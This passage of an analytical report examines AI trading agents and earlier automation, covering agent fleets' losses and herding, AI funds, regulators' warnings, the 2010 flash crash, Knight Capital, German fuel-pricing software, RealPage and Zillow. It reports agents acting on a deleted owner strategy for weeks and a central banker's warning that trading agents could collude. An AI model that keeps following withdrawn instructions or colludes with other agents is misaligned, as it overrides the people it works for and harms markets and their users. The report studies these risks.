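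Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its value. Owners still withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, so the heaviest losses were probably in small accounts.

Fees explain much of the losses. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would lose half of it even if prices never moved. The organisers deliberately set this fee high and removed the weakest token from time to time. No comparison group of people traded under the same rules, so the losses are weak evidence about the agents' judgment.

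More strikingly, the agents tended to make the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. Of the 908 accounts that bought it on its launch day, 82 still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those were losing money. Holdings also became more alike. The average overlap between two accounts, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 30% to 47%. The agents' shared model probably explains much of this, though owners may also have given similar instructions.

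The second fleet ran from June to August 2026 and traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. Users created more than 500 agents, of which about 100 were active at a time, nearly all on the model Qwen3.7-plus. Most did paper trading, or simulated trading at live market prices, and started with a pretend $10,000. Barton and colleagues compared them with retail traders on the same exchange who had between $1,000 and $100,000.

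| Mid-August 2026 | Agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade, over four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Share of trades that bet on a rising price | 78% | 60% |

The agents' 41% comes from only 353 trades. If those trades were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. But trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together, and Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes margins about 2.5 times too narrow. The true margin could therefore be about 13 points, more than the gap between the agents and the retail traders.

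The longer record is stronger evidence that the agents traded badly. They lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July, mostly in simulated money, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulation also overstated their performance, because it let them trade any amount without moving the price, charged nothing for holding a position and closed failing positions later than the real exchange would have.

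### Leverage and liquidation

Leverage means trading with more money than one puts up. Suppose an agent stakes $1,000 and in effect borrows $4,000 to hold a $5,000 position, which is leverage of five. If the price rises by 4%, the agent gains $200, or 20% of its stake, and if the price falls by 4%, it loses the same amount.

A 20% fall would use up the whole stake, so the exchange closes the position a little earlier to avoid a loss of its own. This is called liquidation. If the exchange requires at least $50 of the stake to remain, it sells after a 19% fall. The agent has then lost $950, even if the price later recovers.

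The safe amount of leverage depends on how much the price moves. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 completed positions into six equal groups by the volatility of the market when the agent entered. Median leverage was five in every group.

| | Calmest sixth of positions | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical price move in an hour | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| Median position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
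| Positions that ended in liquidation | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. The 19% fall that wipes out the example position is more than twelve times the typical daily move in the calmest group, but only about twice that in the most volatile. To keep its risk the same in the most volatile group, an agent would have to cut its leverage from five to slightly below one, which means not borrowing at all. Instead, the agents took larger positions in the more volatile markets.

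Liquidations ended only 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 hit agents that followed price trends and had their trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held about 11% of positions, and nearly one in five of their positions was liquidated. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. Owners who wanted constant trading may have been reckless in other ways too, so the frequency setting may not have caused all of the difference.

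Barton and colleagues calculated that the fleet would still have lost money, but less, if software had automatically closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result would have improved by 0.39 percentage points, mostly because the rule would have prevented disastrous losses. Such protection can fail in practice. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their intended protective orders.

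### Settings, screen layout and written strategy

Owners could control their agents with a written strategy and five sliders, including ones for risk and trading frequency. Barton and colleagues conclude that the sliders and the surrounding software influenced the agents' behaviour more than the written strategy did. In the second fleet, each of the four steps up the risk slider raised an agent's leverage by about 0.4.

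Their best evidence concerns a list of nine contracts that the software showed each agent: the three whose prices had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. Listed contracts made up 46.5% of the agents' new positions, whereas random choice would have given 8.9%. Large price moves attract traders anyway, so to test whether the list itself mattered, the researchers compared the third-biggest riser, which was on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which wasn't. The two barely differ, yet agents chose the third 1.75 times as often.

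A company could therefore change what its agents buy just by lengthening a list. Whoever designs the list has some actual authority over the decision, as does the AI system that picks three acquisition targets for a board.

The evidence on written strategies is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. In the first fleet, the sliders set firm limits. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 1.5% of their turns, and in 4% if the owner insisted in writing on more trading. In the second fleet, written strategies often overrode the frequency slider, and when owners named a specific level of leverage, agents followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84. Owners in the first fleet who wrote concrete, numerical instructions were also much more likely to make a profit. Owners' written instructions seem to matter when they are precise and the software lets the agent act on them.

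Making agents think about the risk of liquidation did little good. Before opening a position, agents stated in 45% of cases how far the price would have to move to cause liquidation, but these positions were the same size as the rest. Of these positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest, probably because agents mentioned the risk mainly when they were trading aggressively. A leverage limit in the trading software would be more reliable.

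Agents also followed instructions that no longer existed. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions based on a deleted strategy and was still citing it three weeks later. A firm that changes its trading policy would need to check that its agents' stored notes have changed too.

### A replay with a stronger model

The two fleets ran on mid-sized models, so a stronger model might have traded better. To find out, Barton and colleagues recorded 416 situations over seven days and gave each one to Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. They scored each choice by how far its result fell short of the best achievable result. All three models fell short by about 2.6% on average, with no significant difference between them. Running the test cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen3.7-plus.

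The models differed in consistency. When the researchers removed the option to do nothing and presented each situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in 90–95%. All three models chose about as well as chance, so greater consistency didn't lead to better choices.

This test is narrow. Two of the three models are closely related, and all three had only the information that the platform had collected. The test can't show whether a stronger model would have searched for better information or done well over a year. There may also be little useful information for any model to find. AI systems now forecast world events about as well as professionals, but a trader profits only by knowing something that the price doesn't already reflect, and thousands of others are reading the same news.

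Barton and colleagues work for DX Research Group, which built both platforms. They report that the agents lost money, and they withdrew three of their own earlier findings, which makes the bad results more credible. Their view that the surrounding software matters more than the model deserves more caution, because building that software is their business.

### Two live tests from 2025

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models live prices and news for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. No real money was at stake. Each model divided one portfolio among 15 large American stocks and cash, and another among bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events.

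All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. Success in one market barely predicted success in the other. A model's stock returns also had almost no relationship to its general ability, as measured by a popular ranking based on users' votes. A version of Qwen3-235B came last in both markets, which is another reason not to treat the first fleet as typical of AI.

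*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested agent designs as well as language models. Its Agent Market Arena ran four agent designs on five models each in August and September 2025. Some designs used a single agent with a memory, while others used a team of specialist agents that advised a manager agent. Once a day, each design chose whether to buy, sell or hold Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether.

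Qian and colleagues tested 20 combinations of agent design and model on four assets, and the agents beat buying and holding in 23 of 80 cases. These results don't support their conclusion that agents consistently beat an investor who buys and holds. Sixteen of the 23 cases were on BioMarin, whose price fell, so an agent could beat holding just by staying out of the market. Holding Tesla earned 47%, more than any of the 20 combinations, though the best earned 41% with slightly less risk relative to its return.

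They also found that the agent's design affected returns more than the model did, which agrees with what Barton and colleagues say about software. However, on each asset, one design earned exactly the same return with all five models, so the model apparently had no influence on its trades. Including this design in an average will therefore make models look less important than they are.

### Why 50 days cannot separate skill from luck

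Suppose an agent is skilled enough to beat the market by 2% a year on average, and luck typically moves its yearly result by 5% in either direction. Over fifty trading days, about a fifth of a year, skill adds 0.4%, while luck typically adds or subtracts 2.2%. The skilled agent would beat the market in about 57% of such periods, and an agent with no skill would do so in 50%.

The effect of skill grows in proportion to time, but the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad periods partly cancel out. This agent's advantage would take 25 years to reach 50% (ignoring compounding), twice the typical effect of luck over that period (25%).

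Testing many agents at once makes the winner look better than it is. If 21 agents had no skill and independent luck of this size, the best would beat the market by about 4% on average. In LiveTradeBench, GPT-4.1 came first on stocks, but it was only 2.6 percentage points above the average of all 21 models, a gap that luck could easily explain.

Barton and colleagues saw the same problem on a small scale when they ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other made $21. In another, one made $17 and the other lost $38.

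Short tests reveal a trading agent's habits better than its ability to make a profit. The agent decides how much leverage to use on every trade, so a few weeks are enough to show whether it ignores volatility. A firm testing an agent would learn more from how it sizes its positions than from its first quarter's profit.

### Brokers that let customers' agents trade

Retail brokers began offering agent trading widely in 2026. Robinhood and Webull let customers connect Claude, Codex or another agent to an account, where it can buy and sell by itself, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Moomoo introduced agent trading in April, and its American chief executive estimates that agents could account for 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year. In September, the investing app Public extended its agents to prediction markets, as Grigera Naón (2026)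 reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*.

This is delegation in the strict sense. Robinhood limits the risk by keeping the agent's money in a separate account and notifying the customer of every trade.

The published results are mostly anecdotes. One 19-year-old customer told the Journal that an account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, with one options trade returning over 500%. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, follows a software engineer, Jake Nesler, whose agent made 7% in 30 days of paper trading while the S&P 500 rose about 4.5%. At one point the account was 22% below its peak. The agent kept choosing large, safe companies until Nesler pushed it towards riskier trades. He also gave it about $30 of real money for prediction markets, all of which it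 lost. People whose agents lose everything are less likely to talk about them, so such stories probably make agent trading look more profitable than it is.

Hindustan Times also cites a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research in which researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios of highly valued companies that were often in the news, and these portfolios did no better than passive benchmarks. If many customers' agents have these preferences, they will tend to buy the same shares.

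Brokers and exchanges profit from agents whether or not their customers do. Bots trade often, and exchanges depend on trading volume for revenue, according to the Bloomberg story. A platform paid for each trade has an incentive to make its agents trade often, but in the second fleet, maximum activity was associated with far more liquidations.

### A one-person firm and machine-run funds

Brian Kelly, who used to run a cryptocurrency hedge fund, now has a firm called Bracket22 staffed by AI agents. One does technical analysis, one tests quantitative strategies, one looks for flaws in the others' arguments and one coordinates the rest. Kelly told CNBC, in an interview reposted by Formosa Deportiva, that the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million in labour-related costs at the old fund. The firm invests only Kelly's own money.

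Kelly makes the final decision on Bracket22's trades, although Hedgeweek's *Bracket22's AI-only hedge fund model cuts costs* makes the firm sound fully automated. The agents replace the analysts and only recommend trades, while Kelly keeps the portfolio manager's job. Bracket22 has shown that research can become much cheaper, but it has published no returns, as 华尔街见闻's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”* notes, so it has not shown that its trades are good.

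Other new funds promise to give AI a larger role. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes Epicenter Capital, a three-person fund built around an AI system called Eve. According to Collab365's *Instacart co-founder launches $100 million hedge fund run by AI agents*, a fund called Abundance plans to have agents research, decide and trade without human intervention. Neither account gives results. Sify reports that Minotaur Capital, a Sydney fund with no human analysts, earned 13.7% in its first six months, to January 2025, while world shares rose 6.7%. Six months is too short to tell whether this was due to skill.

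Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms, has a longer record with its AI fund, which it launched in late 2023. NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* says that the fund bases its decisions primarily on machine learning. The fund managed over $4.5 billion by October 2026 and had returned 13.2% a year since its launch, according to KSL's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*, a Reuters story.

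| Return | Bridgewater's AI fund | Bridgewater's main fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 34% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 16.4% | 18.4% |
| Both periods together | 29% | 59% |

The AI fund also beat the S&P 500, which rose 11.5% in the first nine months of 2026. These figures show that a fund based on machine learning can attract billions of dollars and make good returns, but not that machine learning chooses investments better than Bridgewater's people, whose main fund did better in both periods. The main fund may take more risk, though, and its two strong years may not be typical, since it earned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024.

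### What the largest firms allow

凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This seems to conflict with the accounts of Bridgewater's AI fund. Both could be true if people at Bridgewater approve what the system proposes, or if the Financial Times meant agents built on language models and not older kinds of machine learning. The published accounts don't show which explanation is correct. For the same reason, a fund's description of itself as "AI-run" gives little information about who can stop a trade.

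Other reports also suggest that large firms are using AI more without giving it the final decision. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* describes growing use in investment research and operations. Professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them employed for a while. The traders have an interest in saying so, but their employers' reported policies are consistent with this view.

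The delegation condition helps explain the difference between small investors and large firms. A customer who puts $3,000 into a separate account and doesn't borrow can lose only that amount, while a bank whose agent makes a huge bad trade could lose billions and its clients' trust. Large firms also have skilled traders, so an agent has to perform better there to add anything.

### Agents that act alike

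Regulators worry about what happens if many firms delegate trading at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, examined how several agents responding to similar information could affect markets. The Committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility and make it harder to raise cash or trade. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which sets out the Committee's views, says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting ones, and that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together.

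Agents that sell at similar points can make a fall in price much worse. Suppose 50 firms each have an agent that holds $2 million of the same share, and every $10 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Bad news then pushes the price down by 3%. If the first agent sells after a fall of 3%, the second after 3.5%, the third after 4% and so on, only the first one sells, and the price falls by just another 0.2%. If all 50 agents sell after a fall of 3%, they sell $100 million of shares and the price falls by another 10%.

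Selling after a 3% fall may be a sensible rule for any one firm, but it does harm when every firm follows it. Much of that harm falls on other shareholders, so no firm has enough reason to choose a different rule. Human traders can cause the same problem. In 2007, several funds with similar computer-based strategies rushed to sell at once and suffered deep losses. But selling takes longer when people have to approve each sale, which gives buyers time to arrive.

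The rush into FEET shows that agents can crowd into the same trade within an hour. It is only a partial guide to larger markets, because those agents all ran on one model and chose from just 12 small tokens. Banks and funds have different models, data and aims, though sharing suppliers could reduce that variety. Few financial firms give agents broad autonomy so far, so the Committee's warning is mainly about what could happen as more do.

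In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Committee, also warned in November that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to study herding by agents. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, the work includes considering whether to require circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A pause would give people time to find the fault. But if the agents still had the same model and instructions when trading resumed, they could all start selling again.

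## Earlier automation of trading and pricing

In the 1990s, people arranged most trades in shares and futures. Computers have since taken over nearly all of that work, and software now helps set the price of fuel, flats and houses. If competition leads firms to remove people from decisions, it should have done so in these markets. It has in trading, because a dealer who reacts more slowly than the others loses money. The evidence from pricing is weaker. The best-documented trading accidents happened because firms lacked checks that would have cost very little.

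### Why speed rewards automation

Some trading opportunities are obvious to everyone at the same moment. Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 is worth $99.99 a share, and a dealer has a standing offer to sell at $100.00. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, which makes the fund worth $100.10. Anyone who accepts the dealer's offer before the dealer can cancel it makes 10 cents a share. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

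The dealer has to recover the loss from other customers. If the dealer sells to ten ordinary customers for each sale to a sniper, the 1 cent earned from each of the ten covers the 10 cents lost. A dealer with a faster computer could cancel some offers in time and either keep the money saved or charge customers less. A human dealer needs about a fifth of a second to react, so would never cancel in time.

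Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges for the race to trade faster. An exchange handles orders one at a time, so the trader whose order arrives first takes the whole gain, even if it arrives only a millionth of a second ahead. They propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. Traders would then have to compete on price, because a tiny advantage in speed would rarely matter.

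Budish and colleagues also measured how long price gaps lasted between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition shortened the gaps but did not make them less profitable, so firms kept spending to be first. In 2010, one company completed a $300 million cable that cut the round-trip time for messages between New York and Chicago by about 3 milliseconds.

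Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured the races directly. Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers therefore obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in 2015. The table shows their results for the 100 largest companies, except for the last row, which covers all 350.

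| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average gain from a race | About £2 |
| Cost to other trading | About £5 on a trade of £100,000 |

Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that exchanges could reduce investors' trading costs by 17% by eliminating the races, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. The races' share of trading volume depends on how one defines a race, and rises to 44% with a window of up to 3 milliseconds.

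These costs to investors are small, and the benefits of automation outweigh them. Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic trading has clearly reduced the overall cost of trading, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

This is good evidence that competition can make human approval impossible. A firm that asked a person to confirm each order would lose every race, however good that person's judgment. But the race for speed does not by itself explain why people left the trading floor. By 2005 the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds, too short for any human to exploit, so the later race was between machines. Computers were also cheaper than dealers, and firms would probably have adopted them for that reason alone.

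### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

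At 2:32 pm, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on the price and no minimum time for the sale.

Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 450 contracts after a minute in which traders exchange 5,000. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program will sell 3,600, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

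High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first, then sold to reduce their holdings. They often took the last few contracts available at a price just before it moved. By 2:45 pm, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, the E-mini had fallen by 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, without anyone having to work out first what had gone wrong. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and it rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

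Many individual shares kept falling after the pause, and small investors were among those who lost money. For example, someone might own a share worth $40 and have told a broker to sell if it drops to $36. Such an order normally accepts whatever price is available once the share reaches $36, so if the buyers have disappeared, it might sell at $10. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades, many of them from retail customers, took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but not the sale of an investor who had sold at half the earlier price.

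Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The official account of what triggered it drew partly on their preliminary analysis, so the two sources are not independent.

A large sale can also push down prices when people carry it out. But according to the official report, the same company had earlier sold a similar number of contracts using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours. On 6 May, the program finished in about 20 minutes. It had no price limit, which the company could have set without giving up automation.

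### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

The software that failed was an order router. It took a customer's order, such as one for 10,000 shares, and divided it into smaller orders that it sent to different exchanges. The accident developed as follows:

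1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled an order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
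4. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check.
5. On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them.
6. When the market opened, the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it to stop.

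The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault.

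Knight and its shareholders bore most of the direct loss, and the company merged with a rival the following year. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight seems simply to have overlooked the risk. The usual explanations for excessive risk do not fit this case well, because Knight bore most of the cost of its failure and the missing check would not have slowed its trading. If a second technician had needed an hour at a cost of $200, the check would have been worthwhile even if it prevented such a loss only once in two million updates. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, and it responded by fixing that system without reviewing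 the others.

A firm that gives an AI agent authority over trades could make the same mistake by testing the agent's judgment carefully but forgetting an old permission or an unused account. A limit that automatically blocks further orders would protect the firm in either case, while a person watching a screen may not understand the problem before the firm loses more than it can afford.

### What the new controls achieved

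Regulators responded to the flash crash by slowing trading when markets were under stress. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) describes how, from June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five. In September, the SEC extended the pauses to about 1,000 companies and some funds. An official committee also wanted firms to show that they had tested how their algorithms would behave in volatile markets, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

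The SEC also adopted a market access rule in November 2010, which requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits. The rule took effect in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's accident, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. In their review, they mostly listed the controls Knight already had and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given other brokers a strong reason to check their own systems.

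A trading pause after a 10% price move helps when buyers have disappeared, as they did in the flash crash. It does little to stop a broker that is buying the wrong shares at nearly normal prices. Stopping that requires a limit inside the firm.

It is hard to tell whether such accidents have become rarer, because the public learns about the expensive ones but rarely about mistakes that controls block. Serious failures have continued. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a warning that should have stopped the order. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell briefly, and British regulators later fined the bank about £62 million.

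### German fuel stations

Fuel pricing provides better evidence of what happens to customers when local rivals automate. Germany requires fuel stations to report their price changes, so researchers can track each station's prices closely. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017.

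The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, list four signs:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
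- how strongly it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, soon after the software arrived. The method probably misclassifies some stations, since a new manager could also start changing prices more often.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore looked at adoption by the brand's other stations. If many of them adopted, headquarters was probably encouraging it, perhaps with a subsidy, for reasons unrelated to any one station's local market. This method fails if headquarters made other changes at the same time that also raised margins.

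Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, though the effect depended on local competition. The table combines the published results with those from an earlier version of the study by Assad and the same co-authors.

| Local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| A station with no local rival adopts | No increase |
| One of two stations adopts (earlier version) | No change |
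| Both of two stations adopt (earlier version) | 28% increase |
| All stations adopt in markets with two or three | Almost 40% increase |

A 28% increase in a petrol station's margin adds little to the price drivers pay, because the margin is a small part of that price. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the increase adds about 2.2 cents per litre, or about 90 cents to a 40-litre tank.

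The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations without rivals should have gained too. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Calvano and colleagues' simulated programs kept prices high in a similar way, by punishing cuts. But fast reactions can also raise prices without a punishment strategy. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or fuel brand.

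The study offers only limited support for the claim that competition forces firms to delegate. The average margin in a two-station market didn't change when only one station adopted, so there is no sign that its rival had to follow or lose money. When both adopted, both gained at their customers' expense, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would have left both worse off. But margins don't measure how much fuel each station sold, so the first adopter might have taken customers from its rival, which would have put some pressure on the rival to adopt as well.

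The stations seem to have delegated pricing decisions to the software, not just asked it for advice. Software companies say that a large majority of their customers let the programs run without human intervention. The companies have a reason to exaggerate, because this makes their product look reliable, but a station that changes its price many times a day would struggle to approve every change by hand.

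### RealPage and American rents

RealPage sells software that recommends what rent landlords should charge for each flat. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024. The central allegation, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Question How Big Tech Uses AI to Shape Markets*, is that the recommendations relied on competitors' nonpublic data. Clark and Ershov report that tenants and others had already filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023.

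Suppose a landlord rents out 100 flats at $2,000 a month each and considers raising the rent to $2,100. If rivals keep their rents low, eight tenants leave, and the landlord's income falls from $200,000 to $193,200 a month. If rivals raise their rents too, only three leave, and income rises to $203,700. A landlord who knows what rivals are charging and expects them to follow similar recommendations takes much less risk in raising the rent.

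Lawyers call this kind of arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion. The software company is the hub and the landlords are the spokes, so the landlords can coordinate through the company without talking to each other. The case against RealPage depends on landlords having contributed private information, whereas the fuel stations may have reached high prices without sharing any.

Landlords handed over less formal authority than the fuel stations did, because they could reject the software's recommendations. But the Department of Justice alleged that RealPage made it easier to accept recommendations than to reject them, and encouraged landlords to let the software accept some automatically. Landlords who did this were letting the software act within limits, rather than only taking its advice. Even without automatic acceptance, the software could influence rents across a city if most landlords usually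 followed its recommendations.

In November 2025, the Department of Justice and RealPage proposed a settlement that would allow the company to keep selling its software. RealPage would no longer use competitors' private data to calculate current rents, and could train its models on that data only if it was at least a year old. It would also redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Landlords could still delegate pricing to programs that don't share private data. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish how much the software raised rents.

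### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from owners in 2018. Software estimated what a home would sell for a few months later, and Zillow made an offer, carried out minor repairs and put the home back on the market. Zillow had told investors that it wanted to buy thousands of homes a month, but early in 2021 it was falling behind its plans and buying fewer homes than its main rival, Opendoor.

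Press reports later described an internal drive to buy faster, which staff called Project Ketchup because the aim was to catch up. According to these reports and a shareholder lawsuit, managers added money to the software's valuations to make offers more attractive and stopped the company's pricing staff from challenging the results. These accounts rely largely on former employees, who had reason to blame their managers.

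The drive raised volume. Zillow bought 9,680 homes between July and September 2021 and sold only 3,032. By then, house prices were rising more slowly than it had expected. In November, it reduced the value of the homes it owned by $304 million, or about $30,000 each, and warned of further losses of at least $240 million. It closed the business and announced plans to cut about a quarter of its staff.

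Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of predicting house prices. That is part of the explanation, and pricing errors would have been a problem even if the software had been right on average. Suppose half of a company's offers are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low. If 80% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $9,000 on the homes it buys. Local staff can reduce this loss if they notice problems the software can't detect, such as a noisy road or a damp basement, so taking away their power to challenge offers removes a useful check.

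The managers' choices probably mattered more than the forecasts in 2021. Opendoor faced the same slowdown and bought even more homes that quarter, but had no comparable write-down at the time. If Zillow's managers did raise offers above the software's valuations, they paid more than their own forecasts justified, which better software would not have prevented. Forecasts can also lead to losses, however. Opendoor lost more than $900 million in the third quarter of 2022, after interest rates had risen sharply.

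Of these cases, Zillow's most closely fits the argument that competition leads firms to delegate unsafely. Under pressure from a rival, Zillow removed a human check to move faster, and it lost a great deal of money. But it removed the check from only one part of the process, and senior executives made the most damaging decisions. Competition also did not force Zillow to continue, because it could leave the business and keep its profitable website.

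### How far the history applies to strategy

Corporate strategy has no equivalent of the trading races won by ten millionths of a second, so a rival whose AI chief executive decides in a minute gains little from that speed. The pressure to adopt AI outside trading also looks milder than its promoters suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a paper by the international business lobby BIAC, warns that companies that don't adopt AI may fall behind. But it cites a survey in which most companies that saved money by using AI in part of their business cut that part's costs by less than 10%. A company can survive for years with costs slightly higher than its rivals'.

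Slow results also create a danger that trading firms rarely face, because a firm can make many decisions before it learns whether the first ones were good. Zillow was buying about 105 homes a day in the summer of 2021. If it took four months to buy, repair and sell a home, Zillow would have bought more than 12,000 before it learned from the first sale that it was paying too much. A company that makes four strategic decisions a year and waits three years for results makes only 12 in that time, but any one of them could be large enough to ruin it.

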